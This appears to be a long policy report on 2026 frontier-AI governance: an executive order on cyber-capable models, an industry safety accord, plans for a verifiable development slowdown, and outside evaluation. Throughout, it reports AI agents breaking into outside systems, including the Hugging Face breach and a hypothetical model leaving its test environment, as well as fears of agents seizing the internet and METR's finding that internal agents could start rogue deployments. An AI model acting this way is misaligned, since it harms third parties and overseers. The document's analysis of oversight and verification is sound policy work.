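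*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies over regulating them. After the signing, David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as quoted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). There is a serious argument behind that phrase, because a company that has vouched for its own model cannot deflect blame for an accident by pointing to a government test the model passed.

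Voluntary commitments are also quick to make. The six companies signed the Accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Congress, meanwhile, was at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals the House's own AI task force had made less than two years earlier.

The China argument is strongest against waiting periods and much weaker against a duty to report break-ins or publish an audit, since neither would delay a release. The argument that companies know their systems best also looks weaker after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice break-ins by their own models. If outsiders cannot get into these models, the auditors the Accord calls for will have the same trouble.

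### What the June order allows

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cyber defence. It directs agencies to protect their own systems and sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Only the third of its five sections deals with how companies release frontier models.

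That section gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking, and to use it to set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

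The order's threshold is based on a model's hacking ability, not on training compute, revenue, or capabilities in biology or automated AI research. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or do most of the work of building its successor, would therefore fall outside the order if its hacking ability were mediocre. This narrow scope reflects officials' alarm about Mythos that spring.

The agencies must also design a voluntary framework with the developers. It would let a company ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, and give the government access to a covered model. The company could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

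Press and legal accounts of the access period differ from the order itself. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) describes a review 30 days before full public release, and Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* also counts back from public release. The order counts back from the day the company plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Companies often give a model to selected customers weeks before the public gets it, so the official wording could give the government access much earlier.

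As in Hassabis's plan, 30 days is only a maximum. The order does not cover what happens when a company skips the partner stage and releases a model straight to the public. Presumably the 30 days would then run to the public release, but outsiders have not seen the framework.

The order classifies the measurement of hacking ability and lets officials share the results with developers "as appropriate". There are good reasons for secrecy. If the details of the test were public, foreign governments would learn which attacks American officials fear most, and a company that knew the questions could keep its model below the threshold. But secrecy also means that a company may not learn how close its model came to the threshold, and nobody outside can judge whether the threshold is too high.

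In return, companies get some protection from conditions on government access, which cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. These conditions are weaker than a contract because the order, under its last section, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A company whose secrets leaked would need other legal grounds to sue.

In a separate clause, Trump ruled out using the order's section on frontier models to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials keep their powers under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, for its June recall of Anthropic's models. According to Mondaq's analysis, taking part in the voluntary framework might also be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that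 stayed out would risk damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

### An unpublished framework

*President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, put the deadline for the framework at August 1. Officials met the companies on August 4, and the administration decided not to publish the framework. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

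The reasons for classifying the hacking tests don't obviously apply to the rules around them. Officials could publish how long reviews last, what companies must hand over and what happens after a worrying result without revealing any test questions. The best argument for keeping these rules private is that companies may speak more freely and accept stricter terms when competitors and reporters won't see what they say or agree to. That may be true, but only someone who has read the framework could check.

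Because the government's reviews are confidential, the public cannot easily tell when they work. If the government found a serious flaw in a model in August and the company fixed it before release, the public would have seen an ordinary release. This secrecy makes it harder for Congress to learn from such a case when it writes a law, for companies outside the group to prepare to join, and for foreign governments to decide whether to trust an American model.

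### The Accord, clause by clause

Trump and the companies signed the Accord at the White House on September 29. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and apart from the signatures it fills one page. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. ("Super intelligence" in the Accord's better-known name just means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.)

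The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It describes four layers of controls and audits, all of which the companies set up themselves.

The first layer is internal controls. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. It should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". That clause directly addresses the summer's incidents, and because it applies during training, it covers unreleased models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

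The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. Such a team could have helped OpenAI when it let its tests continue after the June alarm.

For the third layer, the company brings in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the same controls are "operating as intended". Under either title, the job is an auditor's, with no clear mandate to judge whether the model is safe.

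The fourth layer is a committee of independent board members, who receive reports from everyone in the other three and make sure problems get fixed. Their independence depends on who elects the board. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta and could replace directors whose findings he disliked.

Listed American companies check their accounts in much this way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress strengthened the system through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, a public board inspects the auditors, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The Accord has the same layers of review, but it has no prison terms, no public board to inspect the auditors and no published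 opinion.

Its main verb is also weaker. Webindia123 uses the word "mandate" for the four layers, but the text says companies "should implement" them, which is how Mascellino (2026) reports it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Lawyers generally use "should" for advice and "shall" or "must" for a duty. A later sentence is firmer and says the companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. There is no penalty for a company that fails to do so, and no duty to publish the auditors' findings.

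The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve. They accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but did not commit to supporting any particular law.

The Accord's signatories already disagree about what they signed. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", and Amodei added that ways of dealing with the risks were still under discussion. In Basu's reading of his remarks, Sacks considered the work finished.

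### From one page to deadlines

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how outside audits work and fail.

The task force has since set deadlines for the Accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. This is the clearest progress since September, because the earlier "should" wording set no deadline, and a reporter can now ask on January 1 whether a company has an auditor.

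Somewhat oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before there is a common standard to audit against. The one-month gap matters little if the standards turn out well. The larger uncertainty is how demanding they will be. If the six companies draft the standards at their regular meetings, the least cautious company will have a say in setting the minimum.

The deadline for auditors may require little change at some companies, because METR has already worked with four of the six and Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators. In its published reviews of Anthropic, METR goes further than the Accord requires by disputing the company's conclusions about risk as well as its procedures. The Accord allows either that kind of review or a narrower audit that satisfies the White House, and there is some danger that companies will now replace the first with the second.

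### Whether promises are enough

Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, rejects the whole approach. In remarks to NPR quoted by Duball, he said the only way to reduce the risks is "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race that drives companies to make unsafe decisions. The Accord does nothing to change that race, and five of its six signatories compete directly to sell frontier models.

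Defenders can answer that existing law still applies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. They are suing under a California computer crime statute and argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as an excuse. Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The Accord might even help plaintiffs, since an auditor's report that a company ignored would be damaging evidence, though that risk also gives companies a reason to want bland reports.

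The Federal Trade Commission could also try to enforce the Accord as it stands. It can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so when firms broke public promises about privacy. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the commission answers to the White House, so it would be unlikely to act against a signatory unless the president wanted it to.

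Some supporters of the Accord also have reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

How well the promises work probably depends on why things go wrong. Much of what happened at OpenAI in the early summer was a communication failure that no executive wanted. A strong internal team and an attentive board committee could well catch the next such failure, and companies can set up both without a statute.

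They would help less when a company's leaders know about a risk and accept it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball's summary of that report adds that executives had pressed for faster testing. Under the Accord, such warnings should reach independent directors as well as the executives. If the directors also favor speed, the Accord does not require the company to tell anyone else.

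### The example model

The June order would apply to the example model only if the National Security Agency rated its hacking ability high enough. The April break-in does not show whether it would, because a model needs little hacking skill to enter a server with a password somebody left in a file. Suppose the model does qualify, and the company plans to release it to trusted partners on May 1 and to the public on June 1.

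Under the order's wording, government testers could have the model from April 1. If the 30 days ran to public release, according to some accounts, they would start on May 2. With the earlier date, the testers would be working during the month of the break-in. However, the company is running its own test elsewhere, and the order does not require it to tell them about that test, though the unpublished framework might.

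The order gives the testers no way to delay either release, whatever they find. It also doesn't restrict the model's work on its successor, which has been going on since March 1. Officials could learn about the model sooner than under most of the other proposals, because a company may approach the government during training, but the company may also wait or never approach the government at all.

The order's section on crime directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This does not help the firm whose server the model entered, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent and nobody at the example company meant the model to leave its test.

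Suppose the company had also signed the Accord and set up all four layers. The first layer should prevent entry into another firm's server. It fails, but an alert goes off, and the internal team finds out why it failed and repairs the test environment. The board committee reads about the incident at its May meeting. When the outside auditor arrives in the autumn, the controls are working as intended, and the auditor reports this to the committee.

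This is a better response than OpenAI's in June, and the model is less likely to break out again. The company still releases it on June 1. The firm whose server the model entered may never learn of the intrusion, because the Accord doesn't require anyone to tell the firm.

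## A slowdown that rivals could verify

The Accord leaves each company to supervise itself, so a company that is more careful than the others may fall behind. Many people in the industry want a way to slow AI-driven development at all the leading companies at once. For now, most want only the option of a slowdown, which depends on each company and country being able to check that the others have slowed.

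### From one company's pledge to a staff letter

Anthropic's June essay made it the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In January, Amodei had written that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would continue and nobody could make them stop.

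By June, Anthropic had promised to research systems that would let developers confirm that others around the world had stopped. If such systems existed, it expected to slow down or pause when other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That expectation is weaker than a promise, and it has no effect until somebody builds the systems. Anthropic could pause alone now, but it thinks that would mostly change which company is in front.

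"Pacing the Frontier", a staff letter of July 28, asked the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Its signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace "frontier-wide progress", Nolan reports. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, contained 1,134 names on the first evening, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly half of those signatories worked for Anthropic, which was already promoting the idea, but almost 600 worked for its three biggest rivals. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

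The letter's wording probably explains much of its support. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praises the signatories for separating preparation from intervention and for writing "pacing" where earlier campaigners wrote "pause". But the wording also lets people sign without agreeing on what they would do. In the IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call "pacing" vague and note that it could cover many different policies.

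### Amodei's September plan

On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and called for companies to slow down now. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face breach also made him fear that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

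Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own. Using them to study how AI might go wrong would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give safety researchers much more to study, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

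His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

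Musk replied "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, but Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

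David Sacks said OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down by themselves if they really believed their models were dangerous, according to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). He added that giving up some performance for reliability and predictability was good business anyway. Trump opposed a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, saying that whoever wins AI wins.

Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. On November 30, Amodei published a second part of the essay, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between 14 and 60 days shows roughly how much longer Anthropic would wait if its competitors had to do the same.

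### Why each company keeps going

Economists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down, and neither can see what the other is doing. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company overall, including safety.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
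| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by continuing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B slows and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. B reasons the same way. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

Verification lets each company make its restraint conditional on the other's. Suppose A and B both promise to slow down for as long as each can see the other doing so. A company that cheats and gets caught early ends up with 1, because its rival speeds up again. A company that cheats successfully gets 4. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, cheating yields 4 − 3*p* on average. That is less than the 3 from keeping the promise whenever *p* is above one third, so inspectors who catch cheating only half the time would be enough.

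The required chance of detection rises with the value of a secret lead. If a lead were worth 10, cheating would be worth 10 − 9*p*, and inspectors would have to catch nearly four cheats in five. Recursive self-improvement could make a lead that valuable, since a company might use a small lead to gain a bigger one. Inspectors would also have less time, because detection deters cheating only if it comes before the lead is decisive.

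Verification cannot help if one side prefers the race. For example, a government that thinks the danger is small might score a joint slowdown at 2 and an open race at 3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a slightly different argument against pausing in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter.

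Changing the 0 in the table to −20 represents Bessent's fear of being overtaken. If he thought there was a 10% chance that China would cheat undetected, an agreement would be worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20, or 0.7, which is less than the 1 he would get from racing. With the original 0, the agreement would be worth 2.7 and he should sign. Better verification could win over someone with his fears, but it would have to be very good.

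### Triggers, an end and a judge

Anthropic thinks a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each lab would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The terms would also have to specify what would trigger the slowdown, what would end it and who would act as judge. The June essay left all three open.

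Others have suggested triggers for a slowdown. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for AI developers, relies on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that it is still unclear what would count as meaningful approval. An engineer might click "accept" on a thousand changes a day without examining each one.

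Fist and colleagues propose defining thresholds for kinds of automated research that are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as making existing models more widely useful or making automated research safer. Progress could still be much faster than today's. A company could accept this more easily than an order to stop, but inspectors would find it harder to check because they would need to know which project each group of chips was working on.

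An end date is easy to verify, but the danger may outlast it. A slowdown that lasts until models are safe is harder to verify, and whoever is ahead may want to prolong it while whoever is behind may want to end it. It therefore matters who decides whether models are safe. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends a United Nations process, with a body whose legitimacy extends beyond one group of allies. China would find such a body more acceptable than a panel of American companies, but the United States would probably be reluctant to give it authority over American labs.

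### What outsiders could check

Training a frontier model takes so much computing that it is hard to hide completely. Performing the example model's 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100s, a common chip from 2022, running at 40% of their rated speed. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that would limit training compute and track AI chips. A register of chips would show who could train a large model. It would miss smuggled chips and any that a country made but did not declare, and it would not show whether a company was using its chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so tracking new chips is realistic. Finding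 all the chips already sold would be much harder, and no worldwide register exists.

Inspectors can observe electricity use without the owner's help. Outsiders can already estimate the capacity of large data centres from satellite pictures and planning documents. Power readings might also reveal training, because thousands of chips working in step make demand rise and fall together. But operators already smooth out these swings to protect their equipment and the grid, so a cheat who did the same would have an innocent explanation. A cheat could also make the example run harder to notice by spreading it over a year, using about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, but would then have to wait that long for the model.

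Records of a training run could show how a company had used its chips. The company would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the data and code, and an inspector would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether they led from one copy to the next. This could expose a false account of a declared run, but it would not expose an undeclared run unless the inspector also knew how many chips the company had and could account for each chip's time. Researchers have tried related methods on small models. At full scale, tiny differences in how chips round and add numbers can make a rerun diverge from the original even when the company's account is true.

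Evaluators working inside a company would learn the most. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Unlike satellites, they could find out what a model does inside the company, including whether it is working on its successor. They might miss work at a site nobody told them about, and there would be far more agent activity than they could read. METR's weeks at Anthropic suggest that a friendly company can host such evaluators now. A Chinese company hosting American inspectors, or an American company hosting Chinese ones, would worry much more about espionage.

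Hardware could do some of the reporting automatically. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already use a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the firmware they are running, a process called *attestation*. This helps cloud customers check that they can trust someone else's machine. A treaty would need chips that report reliably on their own owner, who can take them apart and may have a national laboratory to help. Even a chip that reported accurately might show only that it was running an approved program, not what the program was for. Older chips may lack the necessary features. Chip-based reporting is the least mature of the methods for checking an international agreement, but it may be the most useful if engineers can make it work, because the chips could confirm compliance without showing inspectors a company's code.

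All of these methods except embedded evaluators work best on large training runs. But AI-driven development also includes writing code, planning experiments and running small tests. From outside the building, a model writing code for its successor looks much like a model writing code for a bank. The part of the process that most worries the companies is therefore the hardest for a foreign rival to verify.

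Closing that gap could require very intrusive measures. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of its June essay, has listed capabilities that governments might need for a coordinated slowdown. They include tracking important AI researchers, monitoring their computers and making AI models refuse to help accelerate AI research. Many people would accept a register of chips but not surveillance of scientists.

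### The missile precedent

Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, which inspectors checked. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. Inspectors could also demand to see a listed site at short notice, and the host country then had nine hours to take them there.

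The treaty banned a whole class of missile, so a single one found after the deadline would have proved a violation. A slowdown, by contrast, would restrict how companies use chips they may lawfully own. Anthropic adds that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that the inputs to training have many other uses.

The treaty's negotiators did face one similar ambiguity. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled a banned missile, the SS-20, and still made a permitted one, the SS-25, with a similar first stage. American inspectors monitored the factory gate around the clock and could X-ray containers large enough to hold the banned missile, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The closest equivalent for AI would be to station inspectors at the few factories that make advanced chips to count the chips as they leave.

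Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement would probably need inspections for as long as its limits lasted, and it would have to begin with much less preparation. Anthropic notes that earlier verification systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and it does not think the world has that long.

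### What governments could start now

Most of the preparation does not require a decision to slow down. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to lead an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) with industry. The consortium would prototype verification tools and set up hardware on which government, companies and non-profits could test them. It would also run prize competitions with philanthropic money and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two government research funders, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, would run their own programmes.

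A complete demonstration data centre would be particularly useful, because a method that works on one chip in a laboratory may fail on thousands of chips serving paying customers. Foreign governments could also examine the centre before relying on the methods it demonstrates. CAISI would have trouble leading this work without the larger budget that IFP wants it to have.

The report also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways of monitoring foreign computing without the other country's permission. The United States would use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write guidelines on rapid gains in capability. This cooperation may conflict with the report's recommendation to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. China might reasonably wonder whether a chip register was meant to verify an agreement or to enforce American export controls.

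Disclosure would be simpler. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Fist and colleagues similarly want Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. Anthropic already publishes figures of this kind, but another company could define "leading" a piece of research differently and report half the share for the same work. A common definition would let officials compare companies and set a trigger. Disclosure would not catch a company that lied, so it would need whistleblower protections or evaluators to back it up.

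### The example model

Suppose the example company and its main rival, which is in another country, have agreed to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor. Embedded evaluators work at each company, and a joint panel can order both companies to stop development if a model breaks into an outside system.

Training ends on March 1, so the model may not work on its successor until April 30. The April break-in happens during the wait. If the evaluators notice it then, they learn that the model ignores boundaries, and it has not yet written any of its successor's code. Under the 14-day wait that Anthropic uses now, the model would have started on March 15. A 90-day wait would last until May 30, two days before the planned release.

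The evaluators report the break-in, and the panel orders both companies to pause. The rival must stop although its own model did nothing wrong, so it wants proof that the example company has stopped too. Chip and power data can give some assurance that nobody is secretly training a large successor, but they cannot show that the model has stopped drafting the successor's code. The rival depends on the evaluators inside the example company to confirm that, and will probably insist on helping to choose them.

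The company might still release the model on June 1, because the agreement restricts development but not sales. A third company could then buy access to the model and use it to build its own frontier model. An agreement among the leaders would therefore also need rules for customers, perhaps including the refusals on Clark's list. Otherwise, it could speed up a company that hadn't signed while the signatories slowed down.

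### Sceptics, rivals and those who want a halt

Some critics doubt that there is a runaway process to slow. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that making them larger will not produce general intelligence. His argument implies that a plan built around recursive self-improvement is aimed at the wrong danger, though he did sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote in response to such warnings that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train", as Scientific American reported in June. (Others suspect that talk of a pause helps Anthropic sell shares.)

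These doubts have become harder to sustain. In September, an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. It is now risky to assume that AI will never be able to run a research lab, although the proof does not show that it can. Preparation is also fairly cheap. If Marcus is right, governments will have spent money on some chip research and a data centre they did not need. But if they do not prepare and he is wrong, they may have to choose between a pause they cannot verify and no pause at all.

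Sacks's challenge to the companies is partly fair. OpenAI paused some training in August, and Anthropic's new waiting period shows that a company can slow down without a treaty. The payoff table shows why such steps tend to be small. Sacks had also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. It is also odd to tell companies to restrain themselves while rejecting the rules that would make restraint easier.

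China's objection is harder to answer. Amodei wants any near-term slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, and he wants Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling. Beijing called this a Cold War script, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Such a deal would make China safer, but China would have to accept second place while it lasted.

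Amodei seems to expect this, because he ranks possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with its deterrent. China might accept such a limit more readily if it did not come with a promise to keep America ahead.

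People who want a halt now think the companies' conditions are a reason never to stop, because every company can keep racing while it waits for a verification system that does not exist, and still say that it supports a pause. More than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Jacob Coxon, who signed the July staff letter while at Anthropic, resigned in September, writing of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

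The usual objection to a halt, that whoever cheated would benefit if nobody could verify it, is strong for China but weak for companies in the same country, because the US government can inspect their data centres, question their staff under oath and fine them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could require American companies to slow down with almost no further preparation, although preparation would make the policy cheaper and more effective. Such a slowdown could last as long as the American lead allowed, which is roughly the limit Amodei sets himself. It would need a law or order but no new chips or treaty, and the Trump administration has so far shown no wish to support such a law or order.

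## Whether outside experts can tell if a system is safe

Every proposal relies at some point on outside examiners. A government that ordered its companies to slow down, for example, would have to send people to check that they had. Examiners can already show that a model is dangerous, but showing that one is safe is much harder because they would need to know how it behaves when nobody is testing it.

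### Who examines models now

The American and British governments test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. The UK government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) lists hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people among the subjects UK AISI tests. By December 2025, its testers had found some way around the safeguards of every system they had tried, but this was taking longer. According to the UK government, finding a general way past a model's safety rules took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one.

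A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because a more skilled attacker with more time might succeed.

CAISI does similar work in the United States, where the National Security Agency also has a formal role under the June order. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre has helped UK AISI secure its test systems. Intelligence agencies know how foreign states attack networks, so they can set more realistic tests than a private evaluator could. However, they rarely publish the results.

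Security specialists also work with models that they have not been asked to evaluate. In April 2026, through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Participants learn a lot about how well the model hacks but little about whether it respects limits or what it does inside Anthropic, so the programme is a poor substitute for an evaluation.

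Among private evaluators, METR has had the widest access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, running without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

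### One question, examined for nine months

METR's work on automated research at Anthropic shows what a thorough examination involves. METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research enough to be dangerous, starting with Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It criticised that report in May, objecting to the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

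METR then had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, Bot Mutiny reports. They read the private version of the company's August risk report and studied data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes, so it spent much of its time checking evidence the company had produced.

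METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Even with eleven weeks and a great deal of private data, METR could not determine which explanation was right.

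Outside experts could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The public August report said research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, and the experts could not have discovered that omission by testing the model.

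METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted key evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much of the argument is missing, but they have to take METR's word for that part.

What Anthropic changed as a result is less clear. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for automated research and revised rules on redaction and review, all adopted since the previous report. METR's criticism came between the two reports, so it may have contributed. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in development came less than a month after METR published its assessment, but Amodei had been arguing for a slowdown since September and may have planned the wait anyway.

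The terms for outside reviewers changed more clearly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Under terms announced on October 15, Anthropic gave up its veto and may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples of these categories, and reports that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

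The November assessment had begun before that announcement, so Anthropic could still redact any non-public information. METR's next assessment should show whether the narrower categories make much difference, since one of them, "model architectures," could cover quite a lot.

### What each kind of access can show

An examiner's conclusions depend on what the company lets them see. The example model shows how much the answer can vary.

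| Access | What it can establish | What it would reveal about the example model |
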